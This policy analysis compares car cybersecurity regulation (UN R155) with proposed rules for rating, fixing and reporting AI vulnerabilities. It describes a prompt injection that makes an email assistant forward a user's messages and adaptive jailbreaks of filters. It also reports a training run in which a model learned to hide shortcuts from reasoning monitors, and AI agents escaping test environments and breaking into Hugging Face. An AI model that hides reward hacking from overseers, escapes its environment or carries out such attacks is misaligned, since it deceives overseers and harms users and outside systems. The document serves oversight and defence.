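A severity scale should rate repeatability by the success rate after a set number of attempts, measured in tests rather than calculated from the single-attempt rate. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 25 times has about a 72% chance of success (1 − 0.95²⁵). But real attempts are not fully independent. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute reported tests of attacks that used hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent. Repeating the attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas independent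 attempts would have brought it close to 100%.

Skill also needs two ratings, one for discovering an attack and one for copying it. The UK AI Security Institute measures discovery in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Such progress makes discovery less likely but does little against a jailbreak already on a public forum. Smart card certifiers rate discovery and copying separately, as Breier and Hou note, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not.

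### How existing scales would rank the two cases

The two cases get very different CVSS scores. The 2025 prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot worked much like the email example, and Microsoft scored it 9.3. Applied strictly, CVSS gives the jailbreak 0, because the attacker steals no data, alters no files and stops no service. The formula does not count harm to people outside the system, which is the harm the jailbreak causes.

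Several AI-specific schemes have the same gap. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection as critical if it exposes another user's data without any action by that user, and as less severe if the user has to click. Microsoft's bug bounty excludes attacks whose output only the attacker sees. Google's reward programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, offers up to $20,000 for attacks that make a product take harmful actions in a victim's account, but excludes jailbreaks. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a draft scoring system for AI agents in 2025. It combines CVSS with points for traits such as autonomy, memory and tool use, so a chatbot without tools would get few of those points.

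The jailbreak bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI ran in 2025 had the opposite priority. The table treats rewards as a rough guide to severity.

| Scheme | Jailbreak across many topics | Prompt injection with email access |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 0 | 9.3 in the Copilot case |
| Microsoft's classification | Outside the scale | Critical if the victim need not act |
| Google's rewards | Excluded | Up to $20,000 |
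| Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounties | Up to $25,000 | Not covered |
| Vehicle matrix | 5 if the answers give severe help | 4 if the privacy impact is major |

Microsoft's and Google's schemes rate the harm an attacker can do to a customer, whereas the jailbreak bounties rate the harm a customer can do to everyone else. A legal duty would have to cover both. The vehicle matrix is better suited to this than CVSS because it rates each kind of harm separately, and the highest rating can then determine the overall impact. A version for AI could add a category for harm to outsiders through misuse. Averaging the ratings instead of taking the highest would be a mistake, because a jailbreak with catastrophic potential but no effect on privacy would rank in the middle.

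The law should also set a risk value at or above which developers must respond. For example, it could require a response to any vulnerability with a risk value of 4 or 5 and let the developer decide on the rest, provided it records its reasons. The regulator would also have to prescribe the rating method, because developers could otherwise choose one that keeps their scores low, as vehicle manufacturers can with physical attacks.

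### Ratings that go out of date

R155 requires manufacturers to keep the risk assessment current, but the gap analysis found that ISO/SAE 21434 is not explicit about how to update it. According to the analysis, if a new weakness belongs to a known attack path, the manufacturer revises the feasibility and risk ratings. If the weakness belongs to no known path, the original assessment missed a threat.

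In cars, ratings usually change because an attack becomes easier, as when somebody publishes the electromagnetic method. The possible damage changes less, since an attack on the brakes is about as dangerous in an old car as in a new one. In AI models, the damage can grow while the attack stays the same. Suppose a jailbreak gets a weak model to give muddled advice about pathogens. If the developer rates the impact as moderate and the feasibility as high, the risk value is 3. If the same jailbreak works on a successor that can guide a novice through the difficult steps, the impact is severe and the risk value is 5.

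Developers have already had to make such a change. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Earlier jailbreaks that still worked on the new model became more serious, even though the jailbreaks themselves had not changed.

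When a vehicle manufacturer retains a risk because of certain assumptions, ISO/SAE 21434 requires it to record them as a cybersecurity claim. An AI developer that leaves a jailbreak unfixed could likewise record its assumptions, for example that the model cannot give useful laboratory advice. The developer must rate the jailbreak again if a later evaluation shows that the model can give such advice, and should also do so when a product gains a tool.

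### More findings than analysts can check

AI tools are also finding ordinary software flaws much faster than before. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser. In April, Firefox's developer, Mozilla, announced that the browser's latest version fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

The public databases are struggling to keep up with submissions. In April 2026, the US standards agency NIST said that submissions to the National Vulnerability Database had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that those in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. AI is only one cause of this growth. NIST said it would now add details such as severity scores only to selected entries, including flaws that attackers already exploit. Carmakers rely heavily on these databases,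 and they may often have to rate flaws in charging apps or infotainment chips themselves because NIST has not selected them.

Many AI-written reports are also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into many cars, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports they received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. If each report takes two hours to check, finding one real vulnerability takes at least 40 hours at the 2025 rate and about 13 at the earlier rate.

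The car industry already uses AI for some of this ranking. Yang and colleagues built DefenseWeaver, a system in which language models identify and rate attack paths. In four vehicle projects, testers used it to find 11 practical attacks, which the manufacturers and suppliers then fixed. Xiaomi and the supplier UAES have integrated it into their security platforms, where it has generated more than 8,200 attack trees, or diagrams of possible attack paths. Engineers can correct its ratings, and the system uses the corrections in later assessments. This saves time, but an unnoticed error may also influence later ratings.

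Attackers can use similar tools, which makes existing ratings less reliable. In the electromagnetic example, if AI cut the first attacker's work from six months to a week and the expertise needed from expert to proficient, the sum would fall from 27 to 8. That would raise the feasibility from very low to high and the risk value from 2 to 5. A manufacturer with hundreds of old ratings would have to revise many of them when its analysts were busiest with new reports.

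Analysts under this pressure may adopt a stricter standard for what "requires a response" without saying so. An AI rule could make that visible by requiring developers to record how many reports are waiting for a rating and how old the oldest is. The regulator should also sample decisions to do nothing, including automated ones, as vehicle authorities do with updates that manufacturers chose not to notify them about. If a flaw has an easy and safe remedy, developers could use the shortcut in ISO/SAE 21434 and fix it without ranking it.

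## Fixing vulnerabilities within a reasonable time

When a vulnerability requires a response, paragraph 7.2.2.3 of R155 gives the manufacturer a "reasonable timeframe" to mitigate it. The regulation does not specify a number of days or require the manufacturer to remove the flaw. This standard suits AI models better than a fixed deadline for a complete repair, because developers can rarely remove a weakness in a model's weights completely.

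### What counts as reasonable

The UN's official guidance on the phrase began with UNECE's *Proposal for Interpretation Documents for UN Regulation No. 155* (2021), and the forum for vehicle rules adopted a revision in 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Italian guidelines reproduce the revised text, in which UNECE leaves the deadline to the manufacturer but attaches conditions:

- The manufacturer needs a process that derives the deadline from its classification of the risk.
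- It must explain how it checks that staff meet the deadline.
- It should be able to justify the periods it has chosen, which may differ between situations.
- The periods should cover deciding on a response as well as carrying it out.

India's manual from ICAT has the same wording. Both documents list findings that count as failure for most of the eight processes, but neither lists any for the deadline. An auditor who thinks 90 days is too long for a severe flaw therefore has no official benchmark to cite. In Italy, the auditor could instead rely on the monitoring criteria, under which a manufacturer fails if it does not apply updates "in a timely way".

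Authorities could easily disagree about what is reasonable, and a lenient one can approve cars for every country that applies R155. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring each authority to upload its assessment criteria and minimum performance levels to a shared database before granting its first approval. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If the authorities cannot agree, a UN working party settles on a common interpretation (UNECE, paragraphs 5.3.2 to 5.3.5).

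R155 requires the manufacturer to show that its processes will ensure timely mitigation, so one late fix is not automatically a breach, although a series of them would be evidence that the processes do not work. It defines a mitigation as a measure "that is reducing risk" (2.8), which would include switching off a vulnerable feature or adding a filter that stops most attacks. Because the definition sets no minimum, a filter that cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 80% would technically qualify too. An AI rule could keep the definition but would need to specify how large the reduction must be.

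### How long vehicle fixes take

Fixes for cars differ enormously in speed, mainly because of where the manufacturer can make the repair.

| Case | Time to a remedy | What owners had to do | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015: remote control over the mobile network | Almost nine months from the researchers' first report to a patch | Use a USB stick or visit a dealer | 1.4 million cars in the US recall |
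| Tesla, 2023–2025: loss of power steering assistance | Update from October 2023, formal recall in February 2025 | Accept an over-the-air update | About 376,000 cars, more than 99% of them updated by January 2025 |
| Kia, 2024: flaws in a dealer website | About two months | Nothing | Most Kias built since 2013 |
| Subaru, 2024: flaw in a staff website | Less than a day | Nothing | Connected Subarus in the US, Canada and Japan |

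In the Jeep case, a change to the mobile network protected cars faster than the patch did. Within days of the public demonstration in July 2015, the network's operator, Sprint, blocked the route that the researchers had used. This protected even cars whose owners never installed the patch, although the flaw was still in them. R155 would now count such a block as a mitigation.

The Tesla recall shows how much of a fleet an over-the-air update can reach, although the defect was not a security flaw. The 99% figure describes the fleet about 15 months after the update first appeared, so it doesn't show how many cars had the update after one month. Installing an update also doesn't prove that the fix works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to make its Autopilot driver assistance harder to misuse, again with an over-the-air update. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation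 into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because of 20 crashes involving updated cars.

The Kia and Subaru flaws were in websites that could send commands to cars. The researcher Sam Curry and colleagues found that they could unlock and start a Kia after entering only its number plate. Both companies repaired their own servers, which protected every car from the attack at once. Central control makes a quick fix possible but doesn't guarantee one, as Kia still took about two months.

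### Missing dates in public records

Public data do not allow a regulator to derive a reasonable period from what companies normally achieve, even for software in general. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. They wanted to calculate, among other things, how long vendors took to respond to reports, but the machine-readable records did not show when anyone told the vendor or when the vendor acknowledged the report for any of these vulnerabilities.

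Patch dates were also scarce, recorded for only 590 of the vulnerabilities (15.7%). Many of them came from a distributor such as Red Hat, whose patch may have come months after the original developer's fix. After excluding doubtful cases, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 vulnerabilities whose recorded patch came after the recorded exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. They warn against treating this gap as the true period of danger, because most of the exploitation dates only show when a catalogue listed the flaw.

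Substitutes for the missing dates can give implausible results. Sinterhauf and colleagues used the date a database entry was last modified in place of the patch date, and got a median patch time of 1,668 days for critical flaws. But an entry can change for many reasons long after a fix exists. Heartbleed, a critical flaw in OpenSSL and one of their case studies, had a patch within two days. Affected organisations then took more than six months on average to deal with it.

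An AI law could avoid this problem with little extra work by requiring developers to record five dates for every vulnerability that needs a response: when the report arrived, when the developer acknowledged it, when the first protective measure took effect, when the main fix took effect, and when somebody last tested that fix. After a year or two, the regulator would know how quickly developers can act and could set deadlines accordingly.

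### Fixes available to an AI developer

Suppose a researcher reports the prompt injection from the ranking example, which makes an email assistant forward its user's messages. The developer could do any of the following, and would probably combine several.

Restricting access is usually the quickest fix. The developer might make the assistant ask the user before it sends anything, or offer the email feature only to a small group of customers. This takes hours and works even against versions of the attack that nobody has seen yet, but honest users lose some convenience. A developer can also limit dangerous abilities to vetted users. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers trusted access of this kind alongside training, safeguards at the time of use, and account enforcement.

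A new filter takes somewhat longer. The developer collects variants of the malicious email, trains a classifier to recognise them, and checks that it does not block too many harmless messages. Everyone keeps the feature, but an attacker can reword the email until one version gets through.

Retraining may take weeks, and the developer has to test the new version before releasing it. But it may make the model better at distinguishing its user's instructions from other text it reads, which a filter cannot do. Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to email.

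A developer can quickly roll back to an earlier version of a model if that version is still ready to run, as with GPT-4o in April 2025. A rollback helps only if the update introduced the problem, so it won't help if every earlier version also follows hidden instructions. It may also bring back other flaws that the developer had already fixed.

Finally, the developer can withdraw the feature or the whole model. This ends the exposure on its own servers, but users may object strongly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. The replacement was a commercial decision, but a regulator that orders a withdrawal should expect similar protests.

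None of these measures reaches copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### How well the fixes hold

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks, but real attackers adapt by seeing which attempts fail and changing the next one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers beat all the defences they faced.

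Filters around commercial models have done better. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, testers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. In the company's earlier public challenge, the four people who passed every level were among participants who spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total.

Such a result can still go out of date quickly. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5. The method needed hundreds of thousands of queries and set off many alarms. A developer that reviews alarms by account could therefore notice the attempt before it succeeds, whereas one that only blocks individual requests would not.

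Anthropic reported in August 2025 that new safeguards had cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks on its browser assistant from 23.6% to 11.2%. By November, a newer model with better safeguards had lowered the rate to about 1% against an adaptive attacker. The tests were not identical, so the figures show a trend rather than an exact improvement. Anthropic still regarded 1% as a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who reached 10,000 users would succeed about 100 times. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

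A success rate means little unless the developer also reports how hard the testers tried. Finding no successful attacks in an afternoon is much weaker evidence of security than finding one in 1,700 hours. An AI rule should require developers to report the number of attempts, the hours spent, whether testers could adapt their attacks to the defence, and how skilled they were.

### Fixes that only look successful

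A fix can also improve a test score without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score, but separate audits found no matching improvement. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas was less direct but worked better, reducing its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. It also helped to train models on documents about the values Anthropic wants them to have.

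The same can happen with a jailbreak. After training on the reported prompt and a few hundred paraphrases, a model may refuse all of them but still answer the same request when it is disguised differently. This is another reason to test with attacks the developer has not seen.

Google published an even more awkward example in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to detect shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's report:

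- Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair measure of how often the model took shortcuts, the number of shortcuts it didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests the penalty caused the change.

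A developer that judged this "fix" by reading the model's reasoning would have reported a large improvement, even though the problem had become worse and harder to detect. A regulator should therefore not accept a drop in alarms as proof that a fix works if the developer used the signal that triggers those alarms in training. The regulator needs evidence that the developer did not use in training, such as a check of the model's finished work.

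### An example of first-year exposure

Numbers make it easier to compare a slow but complete repair with a fast but partial one. The following illustrative example counts how many days of full exposure an average vehicle or user has in the first year after a vulnerability is reported. A day on which the attack always works counts as 1, and a day on which it works 5% of the time counts as 0.05.

If a carmaker has a patch ready on day 90 and half of the remaining cars install it every 30 days, the average car waits another 30/ln 2 ≈ 43 days and is exposed for about 133 days. If the developer of a hosted model introduces a filter for everyone on day 3 but 5% of attacks still succeed, the average user's exposure over a year is equivalent to 3 + 0.05 × 362 ≈ 21 days without the filter. A downloaded copy that nobody patches is exposed for all 365 days.

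The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Exposed days in the first year |
|---|---|
| Fleet, patch on day 90, half of the remaining cars updated every 30 days | 133 |
| The same, but a fifth of the cars never get the patch | 180 |
| The same as the first row, but with workshop visits, so that half of the remaining cars take 180 days | 260 |
| Hosted model, filter on day 3, 5% residual success rate | 21 |
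| The same, but attackers find a new way through every month and the developer takes three days to close it | 52 |
| The same as the basic hosted case, but with a 30% residual success rate | 112 |
| Downloaded copy, never patched | 365 |

The hosted model loses its advantage over the basic fleet case at a residual success rate of about 36%, which is realistic for a poor filter given how published defences have fared against adaptive attackers. The advantage comes from central control, not from AI itself. A carmaker that repairs a faulty website within a day, as Subaru did, has about one day of exposure, because a correct repair to ordinary code reduces the residual success rate to zero.

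This measure leaves out several things a regulator would care about. It gives the same weight to all harm, whether the attack reveals a shopping list or helps somebody make a weapon. It also gives the same weight to the weeks before an attack becomes public and the weeks afterwards, when many more people may try it. And it does not account for the effect on people whose harmless requests the new filter blocks.

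Its most serious flaw is that it assumes an attacker tries only once. With 25 independent attempts, as in the ranking example, the 5% success rate becomes a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, and the hosted model's exposure rises from 21 days to about 265. Averages are especially misleading for jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, because one determined person who gets through may do all the harm, however well the filter works against everyone else. For the most dangerous topics, the number of hours skilled testers need to get past the filter is a better measure than average exposure.

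### Deadlines when no fix is final

A law that simply required developers to "fix" jailbreaks within 30 days would be impossible to obey if it meant complete removal, and almost meaningless if any new filter would do. A deadline can work if it applies to steps that a developer controls and a regulator can check. For a vulnerability with a risk value of 4 or 5, the law might require the following, with periods that the regulator could revise once it has better data:

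1. Within three days, the developer restricts the affected function or introduces another protective measure, or records why none is needed.
2. Within 30 days, it brings the residual success rate below a set limit, in tests by people who did not design the fix and who may adapt their attacks.
3. It repeats the tests with new attacks after 90 days, and again after any update that requires a new assessment.
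4. If the rate is above the limit at any of these points, the developer must restrict the function until it meets the limit.

The repeat tests extend R155, which already requires manufacturers to have a process for checking that existing measures still work against new threats. The limit should depend on the possible harm. A 5% rate may be acceptable for a jailbreak that produces insults, but hardly for one that gives real help with a biological weapon.

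Under a fixed deadline, a developer that is short of time may block only the exact wording in the vulnerability report, or install a crude filter that refuses every question about chemistry. R155's flexible wording avoids this pressure but makes it hard for an authority to prove that a company was too slow. A compromise would be to let developers set and justify their own deadlines, as carmakers do, with maximum periods for the most serious cases.

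There are precedents for maximum periods. In 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an order that normally gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with newly catalogued flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The order applied to the users of software, not its makers. The 1958 Agreement allows three months for correcting non-conforming vehicles, which would be a long time for a hosted model.

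Some delays are justified. A developer may need a supplier's help, or may have to warn business customers before it changes a model they depend on. The first protective measure should rarely have to wait for either.

### Recalls and emergency stops

The idea of recalling an AI model is several years old. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked what a developer should do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They borrowed from incident response in cyber security and described a range of measures, from limits on particular users or functions to complete withdrawal. Developers, they argued, should:

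- keep control over access to their models
- have a team and a plan ready before anything goes wrong
- agree with business customers in advance that such measures are allowed

The last of these deals with a problem that vehicle recalls seldom raise. A recalled car is repaired and returned to its owner, but a company whose product runs on a withdrawn model may have no product until it has found and tested a substitute. If the contract does not mention withdrawal, the developer may hesitate to withdraw the model for fear of being sued.

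Legislators have since taken up parts of the idea. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly. The EU AI Act's definition of "recall" for AI systems includes disabling a system already in use. If a high-risk system breaks the rules, its provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, although this requirement will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

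A system that OpenAI built for its own research is the clearest example of how fast a developer can act. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it tracks the jobs in which the company's models run for training, evaluation and data processing, and it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to the control system. The next time the job requests output from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay can reach 35 seconds because servers temporarily store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

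If the control system fails or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until the system works again. A car could not safely do the same, because it might shut down on a motorway when it lost contact with its manufacturer. For most AI research jobs, an unnecessary stop only wastes time and money. Stopping a hosted model that hospitals or emergency services rely on may do more harm, so a rule for public services would need exceptions or a substitute model.

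The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, but not the products that customers use. 凤凰网 reports that those run on more centralised servers that the company can already take offline. The 35 seconds are counted only from when a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job. In April 2025, OpenAI took about two days to conclude that something was wrong with GPT-4o, and about 24 hours to complete the rollback once it had begun. A legal duty should therefore set separate time limits for deciding and for acting, as the UN guidance suggests for cars. It should also require regular drills in which the developer restores an earlier version and withdraws a function. Under the Italian guidelines, carmakers can already use such exercises as evidence that their response procedures would work.

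## Reporting to the authority and checking the reports

R155 requires manufacturers to report on their monitoring and fixes at least once a year. EU law gives the makers of many other digital products only 24 hours to report in urgent cases. Most reporting deadlines in AI law fall between these two, but AI laws generally require a report only after serious harm, so they don't cover many of the vulnerabilities that R155 does.

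### The yearly report under R155

Under paragraph 7.4.1 of UNECE's text, the manufacturer must report the outcome of its monitoring to the approval authority or its technical service, including relevant information on new attacks. It must also confirm that the mitigations for its vehicle types are still effective and describe any further action it has taken.

R155 doesn't set a format or a deadline for reporting a particular attack. Manufacturers must report at least once a year, and more often "if relevant", but the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it is. An attack that happens a week after one report could therefore go unreported for almost a year.

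R155's monitoring covers vulnerabilities and threats as well as attacks, so a flaw can belong in the report to the authority even if nobody has exploited it.

The authority must verify the information and, if necessary, require the manufacturer to fix any mitigation that no longer works (7.4.2). If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the manufacturer's certificate. R155 doesn't explain how to verify a report. One simple method would be to compare the report with the flaws that outside researchers have published since the previous one. If the report leaves out a flaw that affects the manufacturer's cars, either the manufacturer's monitoring missed it or somebody decided not to mention it.

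Instead of confirming that a mitigation is "effective", an AI developer should report the latest residual success rate and the testers' effort.

### 24 hours, 72 hours and a final report

The EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers most other products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, its Article 14 has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, as Medam explains. The manufacturer sends:

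1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report, due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the notification for a severe incident

A single platform passes these reports to the national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't start the reporting deadline.

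The CRA excludes approved vehicles. Medium and large carmakers have similar deadlines under another EU law, the NIS2 directive, but these apply to incidents at the company. A carmaker may therefore have to report an attack on its servers within a day but can leave an attack on its cars until the yearly report.

There is little experience with Article 14 so far. Medam, whose searches date from mid-October 2026, found no source confirming a case in which the article's deadlines had started to run. The CRA's fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover apply only from December 2027.

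Some AI developers may already have this duty. According to Medam, the European Commission treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's maker built the software or had it built. This seems to cover the servers behind a downloadable chatbot app. If attackers were using prompt injection to steal users' data from the app, the developer would probably have 24 hours to send an early warning. It is less clear whether a jailbreak would count, because jailbreaks usually don't compromise the product's own security.

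The staged deadlines would suit AI models because a developer can send a warning before it understands the cause of a failure, which it may never fully explain. Japan raised this problem in October 2026 for cars in which one AI model does all the driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such models make it difficult to reproduce a failure or find its root cause.

### Crash reports and automated driving

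In the United States, NHTSA's standing order requires 106 named manufacturers and operators to report crashes, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2026). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and level 2 driver assistance, which requires the driver to keep watching the road.

The order applies if the system was active during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The company then has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. The company includes some less serious crashes of automated vehicles in a monthly report.

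The five days start when the company learns of an allegation, for example from a news story, even if it hasn't verified the facts. NHTSA rejected calls for independent verification because verification would delay the reports. The agency compares companies' reports with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints, and investigates some crashes itself.

NHTSA expects its order to cover 110 companies and produce 9,574 reports and updates a year. At about two hours each, these would take an average of 175 hours per company a year. That is a modest burden, partly because the order leaves a lot out. Companies don't have to report near misses or the distance their vehicles have driven, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

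UN Regulation No. 185 will add in-service reporting to the approval of automated vehicles. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and must continuously monitor and report on real-world performance (UN News, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating countries on 30 July 2026, and it will become binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

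The new regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case and in-service reports than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). AI regulators are in a similar position, because no test before release can cover everything users will ask a model to do.

Defining what companies must report is hard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, commented on a parallel global rule for automated driving. It warned that a threshold based on "medical attention" could include somebody who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. It also objected to counting every crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow, because minor sensor damage can make an automated car undrivable. The Alliance preferred the thresholds in NHTSA's order, although that order also counts tow-away crashes for automated driving systems.

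Near misses could provide earlier warnings. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research in October 2026 that used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test possible warning signs. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For AI models, a comparable warning sign might be an agent's failed attempts to leave its test environment.

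### AI incident-reporting laws

The main AI duties in the EU, California and New York mostly apply after harm has occurred. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Duty and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher |
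| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, published July 2025 | The same, with more detail | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Same as Article 55 | None of its own, but Article 55 still applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: little practical effect before December 2027 | Serious incident linked to a high-risk system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority of the country where it happened | Set by each member state |
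| California's SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act: from January 2027 | Safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

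Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

None of these laws requires a developer to report a jailbreak merely because it works. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
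- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code's deadline for cyber security breaches also covers the theft of a model's weights, but it still requires a breach.

California's law covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer has to report this even if it causes no harm, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

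A regulator may still learn about a vulnerability in other ways, such as through the updated model reports that the Code requires. Large developers in California must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But neither duty requires developers to list known vulnerabilities.

### The Hugging Face break-in under Californian law

SB 53's reporting duty had its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions suggest that this was because no deaths or injuries were reported.

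Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred.

No report filed under any of the five duties appears to be public, nor does any penalty for failing to file one. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish yearly summaries starting in 2027. The state sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the suit concerns inadequate safeguards, not a missing report.

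In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The state later recommended its own changes in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. The recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing during training and after release, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. California has also passed laws on organisations that verify AI systems and on a register of AI auditors, who could help to check developers' reports.

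*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks for later policy. It concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A threshold that excludes the Hugging Face break-in makes this difficult.

An AI law could combine the CRA's deadlines with R155's broader scope. Developers would send an early warning within 24 hours if somebody was exploiting a vulnerability with a risk value of 4 or 5, or if a model escaped from a test environment. Every three months, they would report all other vulnerabilities with those risk values, giving the five dates proposed earlier and the latest residual success rate for each. Both reports would be required even if no harm had occurred.

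### How authorities check one another

Vehicle authorities have little time to object to each other's assessment methods. An authority may upload its methods to the shared database as late as 14 days before granting an approval, and the others have 14 days to comment, so the last comments could arrive on the day of the approval. The authority must also share any later changes to its methods.

After granting an approval, the authority has 14 days to upload it to the same secure database, in English and with the supporting documents (5.3.6). Other countries may study the approval. If they disagree with it, they use the treaty's dispute procedure, with help from a UN working party (5.3.7).

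These paragraphs don't require an authority to share the yearly reports. A country's authority may not learn what a manufacturer told another authority about attacks on its cars, even if thousands of those cars are on the country's roads.

It can also be unclear which authority should receive the report when one issued the certificate and another granted the type approval, because paragraph 7.4.1 mentions only "the Approval Authority". If the report goes to the authority that granted the type approval, that authority apparently cannot withdraw the certificate the other issued.

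GRVA-25-07, the May 2026 draft of the single-authority rule, was meant partly to clarify reporting obligations. France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom sponsored the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A UN working party adopted the rule in September.

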